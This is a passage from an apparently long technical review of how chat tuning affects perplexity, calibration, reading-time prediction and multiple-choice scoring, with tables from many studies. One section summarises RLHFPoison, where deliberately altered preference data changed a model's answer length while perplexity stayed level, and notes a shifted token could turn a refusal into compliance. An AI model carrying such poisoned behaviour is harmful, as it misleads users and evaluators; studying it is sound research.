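| "were" in hypotheticals, usually after "if you" | Llama 2 Chat | 0.14 |
| Exclamation marks after emotional statements | Llama 2 Chat | 0.10 |
| "genus" in entries on ray-finned fish | OLMo 2 base | 0.72 |
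| "said" after a line of dialogue | OLMo 2 base | 0.18 |
| "so much the" before a comparative | OLMo 2 DPO | 0.58 |
| "have a word with" someone | OLMo 2 DPO | 0.24 |

Broadly, the base models predicted archive credits and catalogue formats better, while the tuned models did better on conversational phrases and common constructions. But the OLMo base model was better at predicting "said" in fiction, and Llama 2 Chat's largest advantage was on runs of tab characters in stories.

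Llama 2 Chat was the better predictor in 17 of the 26 groups, although its overall perplexity was much higher. Each group counts once, however common its kind of text is, and contains at most 50 example words. A few very low probabilities also raise log loss more than many small improvements lower it. In the library credits, the base model gave the correct word about 700 times the probability that the chat model did, while the chat model's advantage was a factor of about 1.5 on "were" and about 1.2 on "must". Rerunning the autoencoder from a different random start produces partly different groups, so the list is better read as examples than as a complete inventory.

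### Newer models and missing base models

Evidence on more recent families comes from data compression. A compressor can use a language model to store a text in almost exactly −log₂ *P* bits, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to the text, so a larger compressed file means a lower log-likelihood. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions this way and found that post-training made compression of plain text worse. They report that compression worsened more in the latest models, whose developers add other methods to SFT, and give the example of Qwen3, which went through several stages of reinforcement learning. The families differ in many ways besides tuning, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning caused the larger decline.

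Some base models are pretrained partly on instruction data, which blurs the line between "before" and "after" tuning. ByteDance released two versions of its Seed-OSS base model, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. Yuan and colleagues' efficiency score, which divides compression gain by the logarithm of compute, was 0.17628 with the data and 0.17633 without. By their formula, that is a difference of about 0.002 bits per token. The instruction data therefore barely worsened this model's compression, perhaps because plain text still made up most of its training.

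Yuan and colleagues also measured how much sharpening the probabilities raises the loss when the weights stay the same. They ran base models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. The loss of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, a 23% increase in perplexity. That is comparable to some of the rises after tuning. But temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability, so it can't explain Llama 2 Chat's worse results in the Shannon Game.

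For many current models, only the developer can compare perplexity before and after tuning. Yuan and colleagues could not do so for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 or the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3, because the developers released only the tuned weights. The comparison is rarely possible for closed models, because it requires the probabilities that both the tuned model and its base model give to a text the evaluator supplies. When Kuribayashi and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, they could obtain probabilities for the words in their texts but not the full distribution over the vocabulary. Outsiders therefore don't know how large the effect is in today's leading closed models.

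### Perplexity on the model's own text

Li and colleagues found the opposite change when models scored their own text. They took openings from eleven datasets, let each model continue them, and computed its perplexity on the continuations. The tuned models had lower perplexity than the base models. On their own text, tuned models gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models gave it well below 0.7 on average, on both human text and their own.

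The tuned models' confidence depended on who wrote the text. Li and colleagues counted how many tokens received a probability above one in 100 million at each position. The tuned models had far fewer such tokens than the base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text. An evaluator who looked only at a tuned model's output would conclude that its distribution had collapsed, but much of that confidence disappears on text the model didn't write.

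The sampling method also affects perplexity. Li and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold *p*, here 0.9. This removes the least likely tokens and so lowers any model's perplexity on its own output. At that threshold, 68% of the three-token sequences in Llama 2 70B's text were unique, compared with 33% for its chat version. Lowering the base model's threshold to 0.7 reduced its share to 38%. Even when Li and colleagues roughly matched the two models for variety, the base model remained less certain, including on text made by always taking the most probable token. Repetitive vocabulary therefore explains only part of the difference.

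Their explanation is that tuned models organise long answers around "anchor spans", passages that recur in many answers to the same prompt. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned them with software that biologists use for genetic sequences. A passage counted as an anchor span if it had at least 30 characters and appeared at the same place in at least 20% of the answers. In the tuned model's answers to a question comparing Python and JavaScript, several long spans appeared word for word and in the same order. The base model's answers to a question about gene editing had no common spans, even at the lower sampling threshold. Across all prompts, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers on average.

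Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the internal states of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The classifiers did better when the tuned model was writing its own text than when the base model was writing its own. The base model's internal states also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's text, which suggests that tuned answers come from a narrower part of what the base model can already write.

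From this they argue that writing long, coherent answers trades off against predicting arbitrary documents, because the first requires a model to limit its uncertainty about what it will write next and the second requires it to preserve the uncertainty in human writing. The overlap between answers is well supported, but the claim that anchor spans help the model plan is less so. Text that repeats stock passages is easier to predict from any internal state, whether or not the model is planning, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. Reward training could also produce these passages just because raters liked them. Separating these explanations would require removing the recurring spans and testing whether long answers became less coherent.

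### Which stage of tuning is responsible

SFT can raise perplexity without reinforcement learning. The Falcon models' perplexity rose by 14% to 34% after tuning, which Kuribayashi and colleagues describe as supervised. Of three older OpenAI models, the supervised text-davinci-002 had the lowest perplexity on the Dundee Corpus, at 73.0, compared with 79.7 for GPT-3 (davinci-002) and 84.2 for text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The supervised model also had the lowest perplexity on Natural Stories, where the RLHF model was about level with GPT-3. These models are not known to be successive stages of one training run, so these results show only that a tuned model need not score worse than a base model from the same developer.

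Open releases that include a checkpoint after every training stage allow a better comparison, and two studies from 2026 use them to measure how much tuning narrows a model's answers. *The One-Word Census* asks models for one-word answers in 96 categories and measures how far each model's answers lie from those of other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. The model's own entropy also fell. Part of the drop after SFT comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. But among a handful of candidate answers, the base model already ranked the most popular one first in 68% of categories. SFT left that percentage unchanged and raised the most popular answer's average share of the candidates' probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

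*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the 8B version of Tülu 3 through the same stages and finds that the probability distribution over an answer's first token becomes sharper at each stage. In *The One-Word Census*, DPO and reinforcement learning moved Tülu 3 slightly back away from other models' answers. The two studies use different questions and measures, but both find that SFT narrows the distribution. It is unclear from these studies how much the later stages narrow it further.

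RLVR also changes the probability of whole solutions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled 16 solutions per problem and tracked their perplexity during training. The trained model increasingly wrote solutions that were already likely under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, both correct and wrong, became less probable under the trained model. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the correct ones would have become more probable. Their decline suggests that training narrowed the model to a few ways of solving each problem. Because these solutions were model-written, the results don't show how the probability of human-written ones changed.

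None of these results isolates the effect of each tuning stage on ordinary human prose, but suitable models exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model, two series that go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Scoring the same set of recent human documents with all 13 would separate the effects of the stages.

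### Predicting how people read

People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so researchers use language models to study reading. They usually measure a word's surprisal, which is its loss in bits. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested whether tuning a model towards human preferences makes its surprisal a better guide to human reading.

They used eye-tracking data for the Dundee Corpus and self-paced reading times for Natural Stories. For each language model they fitted two regressions, one predicting reading times from word length and frequency, and one that also used surprisal. The model's psychometric predictive power is how much adding surprisal improved the regression's average log-likelihood. They repeated the test with two measures of entropy, which describe how uncertain the model was before the word appeared.

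Across 34 comparisons in the scores published by Kuribayashi and colleagues, tuning reduced predictive power in 19 and increased it in 15. With surprisal alone, it increased predictive power in 8 of 14. GPT-3.5 always did worse than GPT-3, the tuned Llama 2 models mostly did worse than their base versions, and the tuned Falcon models mostly did better. The researchers suggest that RLHF may do more harm than supervised tuning, but they caution that the model families also differ in architecture and data.

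Among base models, those with higher perplexity fit reading times better, apparently because large models predict words more accurately than people do. Tuned models also have higher perplexity, but in 32 of 34 comparisons they fit reading times worse than this trend would predict. A tuned model's higher perplexity therefore differs from that of a smaller base model, whose errors look more like a human reader's. The pattern held even when each fragment came with an instruction to predict the next word, so confusion over bare fragments is an unlikely cause. The fit improved with prompts based on the theory that readers settle for a "good-enough" understanding of a sentence, but smaller base models still did better.

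Later work supports the trend among models without chat tuning. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews evidence that models fit reading times less well as they get better at predicting the next word, whether they improve through more parameters or more data. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) tested the reverse direction by fine-tuning models to fit human reading times, and their next-word predictions became worse. Neither paper tests whether newer chat-tuned models still fall below the trend line that Kuribayashi and colleagues used.

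## What a change in perplexity does and does not show

Chat tuning usually raises perplexity on human-written text. This rise alone does not show that the tuned model has lost ability, because it has four possible causes. The model may have lost knowledge. Tuning may have made its probabilities too extreme, or shifted probability toward one wording over others that are equally good. Or the evaluator may have left out the chat template used in tuning. These causes can act together, but each can be checked separately.

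### Sharper probabilities

If tuning sharpened every prediction to the same degree, a single temperature can undo the sharpening. Applying a temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. An evaluator can find the *T* that gives the tuned model its lowest loss on part of the human text, do the same for the base model, and compare the two models' losses on the rest. Any part of the original gap in loss that disappears came from excess confidence.

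Suppose again that people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. If tuning pushed "tea" up to 0.9, a temperature of about 2.6 restores it to 0.7, and the loss falls from 1.10 bits to 0.88. If tuning instead pushed "tea" down to 0.3, the loss is 1.37 bits, and no temperature can bring it below 1 bit, because changing the temperature never ranks "tea" above "coffee". Llama 2 Chat's extra errors in the Shannon Game were ranking errors like this one.

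*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that adjusting a single temperature largely corrected the answer probabilities of an early RLHF model. But in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), temperature scaling helped GPT-4 far more than Llama-3-70B Instruct.

A failed temperature check does not rule out sharpening. The RLHF formula reweights whole answers, but software applies temperature to one token at a time, because rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would require a sum over every possible text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that the two operations differ, using a toy model in which raising the per-token temperature lowers the entropy of the whole output over part of the temperature range. A per-token temperature therefore only roughly reverses the RLHF reweighting.

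*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses a related check on text that the models generate. On a set of competition mathematics problems, raising an RLVR model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased its output entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, about the same as the base model's entropy at temperature 0.6. Researchers can then compare how well the two models solve problems when their outputs are similarly random. The check does not show whether human text is again as probable as it was before RLVR training.

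### Text without the chat template

An evaluator can test for a format effect by scoring the same passage with both models in three formats: without markers, inside a user turn and inside an assistant turn. Scoring the base model on plain text and the tuned model inside its template would change the model and the format at once.

Where the extra loss occurs also helps identify its cause. If missing markers raise the loss only until there is enough context to identify the kind of text, the extra loss should be concentrated in the first tokens. The 5 nats that add about 5% to perplexity on 100 tokens would add only 0.25% on 2,000, so a gap that persists through long documents needs another explanation.

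Adding the chat template doesn't reliably help. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six post-trained models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, once with a plain prompt and once with each model's template. Across three collections of texts, the template improved the answers in 8 of 18 comparisons and made them worse in 10. The study tested judgments about texts rather than perplexity, but its results undermine the assumption that a tuned model's poor result on plain text is just a formatting error.

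### A changed preference among wordings

Suppose a base model gives two equally good phrasings a probability of 0.40 each, and tuning changes these to 0.76 and 0.04. On text that uses both phrasings equally often, perplexity rises from 2.5 to 5.7. But their combined probability is still 0.80, so the model is as likely as before to express the right content.

The check is therefore to score several wordings of the same content with both models and add up each model's probabilities. This matters even for one-word answers. In Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment, "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, partly to other spellings of "yes". For longer texts the check is only partial, because nobody can list every acceptable paraphrase.

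*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) shows how much wording affected one tuned model's perplexity. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a mean perplexity of 4.83 on the reference answers in a training set, a lower perplexity on rephrased answers, and the lowest on answers it had written itself. In one of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, the perplexity of individual tokens rarely exceeded 2, which means that nearly every token had a probability of at least 0.5. The weights were the same throughout, so a loss of knowledge cannot explain these differences. However, without the same scores for the base model, it is unclear how much tuning contributed to them.

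### Lost knowledge and the re-training test

Li and colleagues tested whether tuned models could easily regain their ability to predict text. They trained both the base and tuned models further on next-token prediction, using the training portions of the corpora they had used for scoring. Afterwards, the tuned models still had higher perplexity than the base models, even on chats and instructions.

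This weakens the explanations based on format and wording. Training on plain documents should teach a tuned model to handle them and move its wording back towards that of the corpus. If format and wording were the only problems, enough of this training should have closed the gap.

But Li and colleagues present the results only as a chart and do not state how long they trained, so it is unclear whether they trained long enough. The tuned model starts further behind, and the base model also improves during the same training, so a short run could leave a gap even if the tuned model had lost nothing permanently. A stronger test would continue training until neither model improved and plot the gap against the number of training tokens. Li and colleagues claim only that recovery is "not *trivial*".

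Even a full recovery in perplexity would have been ambiguous, because training on a corpus can teach a model new knowledge as well as uncover knowledge it already had. Training on one kind of text and testing on another would separate these effects better. If a tuned model's perplexity on encyclopedia articles recovered after training only on fiction, the model probably did not learn the articles' facts from that training.

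Asking questions before and after tuning is a more direct test of knowledge than comparing perplexity. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measures forgetting (questions a model answered correctly before tuning but not after) and backward transfer (the reverse). For four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting on knowledge questions was 6.8% at 3 billion parameters, 15.0% at 7 billion, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. On language tasks, forgetting was 8.6% to 9.5% and backward transfer was 7.2% to 8.3%, so the average score would have hidden most of the change. Tuned models therefore probably do lose some knowledge, but a tuned model can also get a question wrong because it interprets the question differently or fails to use knowledge it still has.

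### Information that does not reach the answer

Researchers can look for unused knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some fact about the input. If a probe succeeds where the model's own answers fail, the information is present but isn't reaching the output.

Laubrock compared probes with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The study scored each answer as the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the German words for "AI" and "human", so it also relies on likelihoods. Laubrock reports the results as *d′*, which measures how well a score separates two classes. A *d′* of zero is chance, and a negative value means the score tends to rank human texts above AI texts. A *d′* of 1.35 means a random AI text outranks a random human text about 83% of the time.

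Probes reached a median *d′* of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries, while many of the models' answers had a *d′* near or below zero. With the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the *d′* of the answers by 0.34 on average, with declines in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Two other versions of the prompt gave a similar average, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons declined under all three versions. In two models with a released checkpoint for each stage, the drop on textbook summaries occurred during SFT, and later stages had little effect.

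Most of the information about the texts survived tuning. Probes trained on a base model's internal states for the text worked almost as well on the tuned model's, and vice versa. They transferred much less well at the position where the model produces its answer. Even new probes trained at that position did worse after tuning on at least one collection in four of the six model families. Tuning seems to have mainly changed how the models used the information, though in some of them less of it was available when they answered.

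Laubrock also tested true and false statements, where tuning sometimes had the opposite effect. The negated statements were sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and the others covered a range of facts. The highest possible *d′* is 4.54:

| Statements and model | Probe, base | Probe, tuned | Answer, base | Answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
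| Negated, OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Negated, OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Varied facts, OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Varied facts, OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.34 |

The Apertus base model ranked negated statements in the wrong order, although a probe could separate them perfectly, and tuning corrected its answers. OLMo 3 answered perfectly on these statements before tuning and did worse afterwards. On varied facts, OLMo 3's probe results and answers both got worse, as one would expect if tuning had removed some knowledge.

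Probes are also limited, because a successful probe does not prove that the model could have used the information the probe detects. Classifiers that only counted words separated the human and AI texts as well as the probes did, or better, so the information was already in the texts.

In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The labelled examples raised *d′* from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages. A small amount of training can thus bring out an ability that seemed to be missing while making the same judgment worse on another kind of text. The study did not measure changes in perplexity, so it doesn't establish which cause produced the rises that Li and colleagues found. But it shows that a model's outputs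 can get worse while the model retains most of the relevant information.

### Unchanged perplexity, changed behaviour

Evaluators also wrongly infer that a model with the same perplexity as before must behave the same way. Perplexity averages over many tokens, and a few of them can matter far more than the rest.

Suppose tuning lowers the log-probability of one token in 10,000 by 10 nats and leaves the others unchanged. The average loss rises by 10/10,000 = 0.001 nats, so perplexity is *e*^0.001 times its old value, a rise of 0.1%. A perplexity of 8 becomes 8.008. Yet that one token is now about 22,000 times less likely, a fall from 0.9 to 0.00004, for example. If the log-probability of each of the other 9,999 tokens also rose by 0.001 nats, perplexity would barely change.

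When a model writes its own text, such a token can determine the rest of the answer. For example, if the token is the first word of a refusal, the model may now comply with a request it used to decline. A perplexity test misses these effects because it supplies the correct earlier words at every position.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares two models trained with RLHF, one on ordinary preference data and one on deliberately altered data. On GPT-4's answers to AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions, the first model had a perplexity of 5.81 and the second 5.80. But the second model's own answers to test prompts were 36% longer, averaging 85.63 tokens compared with 63.10.

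Wang and colleagues cite the matching perplexities as evidence that the altered model kept its overall quality. They may be right, since GPT-4 rated its answers more helpful slightly more often than less helpful. But perplexity alone would not have revealed the difference in length. A model stops when it produces the closing marker, which is at most one token per answer in a perplexity test. The researchers also measured length on different prompts from those in the perplexity test, so the test may not have covered some of the changed behaviour.

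Comparing the two models token by token would be more informative than comparing their averages. An evaluator could start with the tokens whose probabilities changed most, but would need generated answers to see how those changes affect what the model writes.

### Confident mistakes with low perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can hide a wrong answer almost completely. Their theorem concerns a simple copying task in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and must then reproduce the string exactly.

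Suppose there is an infinite string whose every opening segment the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least *c*, where *c* is above one half. Then for any small margin ε and every sufficiently large length *N*, there is another string of *N* bits that the model copies wrongly even though

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} < -\log c + \varepsilon$$

If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the strings it gets wrong approaches zero, the best possible score, as those strings get longer.

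The proof relies on an earlier result about Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. The result covers Transformers that generate text from left to right and encode position in one of the common ways. If two long inputs have the same length and last symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, such a model makes almost the same predictions for both. Flipping one bit in a long enough string therefore barely changes the predictions, so the model still writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it is divided by *N*.

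Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to every bit of a 10,000-bit string except one flipped bit, to which it assigns 0.001. Its perplexity is about 1.0017, compared with 1.0010 for a string it copies perfectly.

The theorem also assumes that the model always writes its most probable token (greedy decoding) and that there is a lower limit on the probabilities it can assign. The measure conditions each bit on what the model has already written, unlike an ordinary perplexity test. For randomly sampled output, Veličković and colleagues derive a weaker result that depends on how confident the model is relative to the length of the string.

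One experiment compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one, using a small Transformer trained on copying and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to the string.

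The theorem establishes that such failures exist, but not how common they are. An ordinary set of news articles might contain many comparable cases or none. Each failure in the proof comes from changing a single bit in a string that the model copies well, and the proof does not establish how long the string must be in practice. The closest everyday counterpart is a long, predictable document in which one detail matters, such as a standard contract with an unusual date. The proof refutes the claim that low perplexity guarantees a correct answer on every input, but models with lower perplexity may still be better in general.

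### When confidence outweighs accuracy

Even without long inputs, perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Veličković and colleagues show this for a choice between two answers, where a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c* and is right in a fraction *a* of cases:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -a \log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

Different combinations of accuracy and confidence can produce the same perplexity. Joining them gives what the researchers call an iso-perplexity curve, which shows how much accuracy a more confident model needs in order to keep the same score. Two pairs of hypothetical models show how the ranking can go wrong:

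| Comparison | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy improves, perplexity worsens | Old | 80% | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| | New | 85% | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| Accuracy worsens, perplexity improves | Old | 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| | New | 85% | 0.85 | 1.53 |

In the upper comparison, the new model would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the old model's perplexity. At a confidence of 0.99, a wrong answer adds 4.6 nats to the loss and a right one adds only 0.01, so a few errors account for most of the total. In the lower comparison, the old model's confidence is so low that the new one scores better just by being more confident, even though it makes more mistakes.

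Log loss is meant to score a model's probabilities and not just its choices, so it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of accuracy. A chat-tuned model could answer more questions correctly than its base model and still have a higher perplexity.

To see whether such reversals occur in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity ranked the checkpoints well. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

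Perplexity was therefore a good guide on familiar data but misleading on much longer inputs. Something similar may happen with chat-tuned models, which are often more confident than their base models and may be scored on documents unlike their tuning data. But we can't tell from a small network trained on one artificial task how often perplexity would rank real chat models in the wrong order.

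## Option probabilities and the answers models write

Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, even though they grade a model's answers rather than how well it predicts a document, because many evaluators infer those answers from the options' likelihoods. With a chat-tuned model, the most likely option can differ from the answer the model writes.

### Three ways to take an answer

In letter scoring, the evaluator shows the model a question with lettered options and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) reports that the original code for MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, determined the model's answers this way. Lyu, Wu and Aji's own prompt ends with "The correct answer is" so that a letter would naturally come next.

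Full-option scoring compares the log-likelihoods of the options' texts, either as totals or divided by each option's number of tokens. Extra tokens lower the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, reports length-normalised scores for this reason. But normalising can change which option scores highest. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another has five tokens, the first with a probability of 0.08 and the other four with 0.90 each. The short option has the higher total (−2.30 against −2.95), but the long one has the higher average (−0.59 against −2.30). The average favours options whose later tokens follow predictably from the first, whether or not they are correct.

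Some evaluators list all the options in the prompt before scoring each one, and others leave them out. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) found that models scored notably lower on a healthcare exam when evaluators used likelihoods than when they prompted for an answer. The paper attributes part of the gap to scoring each option separately, which prevents a model from ruling out alternatives.

In generative evaluation, the model writes an answer and the evaluator must then identify which option it names, usually by searching for a phrase such as "the answer is B" or by using a trained classifier or a second language model.

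Scoring the options suited base models. A base model may follow a question with more questions, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that evaluators ranked the options because such output was too hard to interpret. If the prompt looks like an exam paper and ends with "Answer:", a letter is the likely continuation, so letter scoring relies on the next-token prediction the model learned in pretraining. It also takes little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one pass through the model for each candidate answer, compared with one for each token the model writes. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes, while scoring four full options takes four and scoring the letters takes one.

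### When the answer does not begin with a letter

Chat tuning changes how answers begin. Suppose a tuned model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply:

| First token | Probability | Share among the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.900 | |
| The | 0.070 | |
| C | 0.012 | 40% |
| D | 0.008 | 27% |
| B | 0.006 | 20% |
| A | 0.004 | 13% |

Letter scoring picks C, although the four letters together have only 3% of the probability. The model starts its reply with "Sure" nine times in ten. If it then settles on A in 80% of those replies, at least 72% of its written answers name A, the option with the lowest score. (Whether C's 40% is a sound measure of confidence is a separate question.)

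The probability that a written answer ends up naming option *a* is a sum over every possible first token *t*:

$$P(\text{answer} = a) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{answer} = a \mid t)$$

Letter scoring uses *P(t)* for the four option letters and ignores all other first tokens. It also assumes that a reply starting with a letter gives that letter as its answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give a counterexample: "A possible answer could be C", which starts with "A" although the answer is C. They call this misinterpretation, and they call it misalignment when the most probable first token is not an option.

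The highest-scoring option can also depend on which tokens are counted. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) adds up the probabilities of equivalent tokens such as "A" and "a", and reports many cases in which this changed the winner. If "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.25, "a" 0.20 and "b" 0.05, then B wins when only capitals are counted, but A wins by 0.45 to 0.35 when lowercase letters are included. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can move probability between spellings of the same word, so a tuned model may need this correction more than its base model does.

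Answer letters can have a small share of the total probability and still be ranked correctly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* defends letter scoring on the grounds that the letters' relative probabilities are still meaningful if a model follows instructions reasonably well, even when it would have opened with filler. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026) reports measurements that support this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a chat-tuned model that accepts images, on science questions with pictures. Going by the reported ratios, the answer letters had a combined probability of about 2 in 100 million, yet the highest-scoring letter was correct 83% of the time. Whether the ranking remains accurate at such low probabilities therefore has to be checked for each model and prompt.

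### How often the two answers differ

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the option with the most probable first token matches the option named in the model's written reply. It covered six chat-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and used 414 survey questions about public issues, each shown with its options in ten different orders. It also used four versions of the instructions. The loosest asked the model to select an option, a stricter one asked for only a single letter, and the strictest asked it to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth added an example of the format.

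On the survey questions, the answer indicated by the option probabilities differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals explain part of this, since the 7B model refused 51.4% of the time, but a considerable share of the mismatches had nothing to do with safety. The strictest instruction produced fewer mismatches than the loosest in every model except one version of Mistral 7B.

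In five of the six models, the most probable letter matched the written answer less often when the prompt included an example of the format than when it gave the strictest instruction. The example's sample answer was "C", and it changed the opinion measured from the probabilities. Llama2-70b-Chat's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time with the example, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

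Wang and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, asking for only a single letter:

| Model | Different answers | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
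| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mixtral's two accuracies are nearly equal even though its answers differed on one question in eleven. Out of 1,000 questions, the methods would disagree on 90. The text might be right on 25 of those, the first token on 21 and neither on 44, so the accuracies would differ by 0.4 points. An evaluator could use either method to measure Mixtral's average accuracy, but the choice would affect which questions are marked wrong.

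The companion study, *Look at the Text*, found a larger gap in another model. Gemma-7b-Instruct scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% by its text. Gemma usually opens by repeating "Answer:", so its letter arrives at the third token. Wang and colleagues tried scoring the letters there, and at the second token for Llama 2, which always starts with a space. Robustness improved slightly but remained below that of the written answers. (Their text score for Llama2-7b-Chat is 43.1%, two points above the figure in *My Answer is C*, although the first-token scores are identical.)

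The study mainly tested whether answers change when the wording or order of a question changes. Wang and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered options, then measured the entropy of the answers in bits. An entropy of 0 means the model gave the same answer every time, and 2 means it chose all four options equally often. When the options were reordered, entropy for Llama2-7b-Chat was 1.04 for answers taken from the first token and 0.68 for answers taken from the text. For Gemma, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, which usually starts its answer with a letter, entropy was 0.52 by both methods.

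They also compared the written answers with probabilities corrected by PriDe, a method that estimates a model's bias towards particular letters and removes it. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers showed less bias than the corrected probabilities. Evidence that a chat-tuned model prefers option A may therefore apply to its first-token probabilities but not to its written answers.

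But greater consistency does not always mean better answers. In the survey experiment, Llama2-7b-Chat's written answers were far more consistent than its first tokens, but a model that refuses a question in all ten orders is also perfectly consistent. Llama2-7b-Chat refused about half the time, so refusals could account for much of the difference.

### How the prompt changes the mismatch

Lyu and colleagues compared all three scoring methods on ten base and chat-tuned models. Some of their MMLU results, in percent, are:

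| Model | Letter agrees with text | Full option agrees with text | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, full option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3 | 26.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 81.4 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.4 | 62.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 59.7 |
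| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.2 | 56.1 | 47.2 | 36.2 | 53.5 |

The scoring method can reverse a ranking. Llama 2 7B Chat beats Mistral 7B Instruct by 5 points when scored by letter, but loses by 7 when scored by text or by full option.

In these results, tuning did not always widen the gap between option scores and written answers. The top-scoring letter matched the written answer more often in Llama 2's chat versions than in its base versions, and the pattern held on two other benchmarks with few exceptions. But base models often fail to answer the question at all, so when a base model's text differs from its top-scoring letter, the text may be wrong. Low agreement is more troubling in a chat-tuned model, because users receive its written answer.

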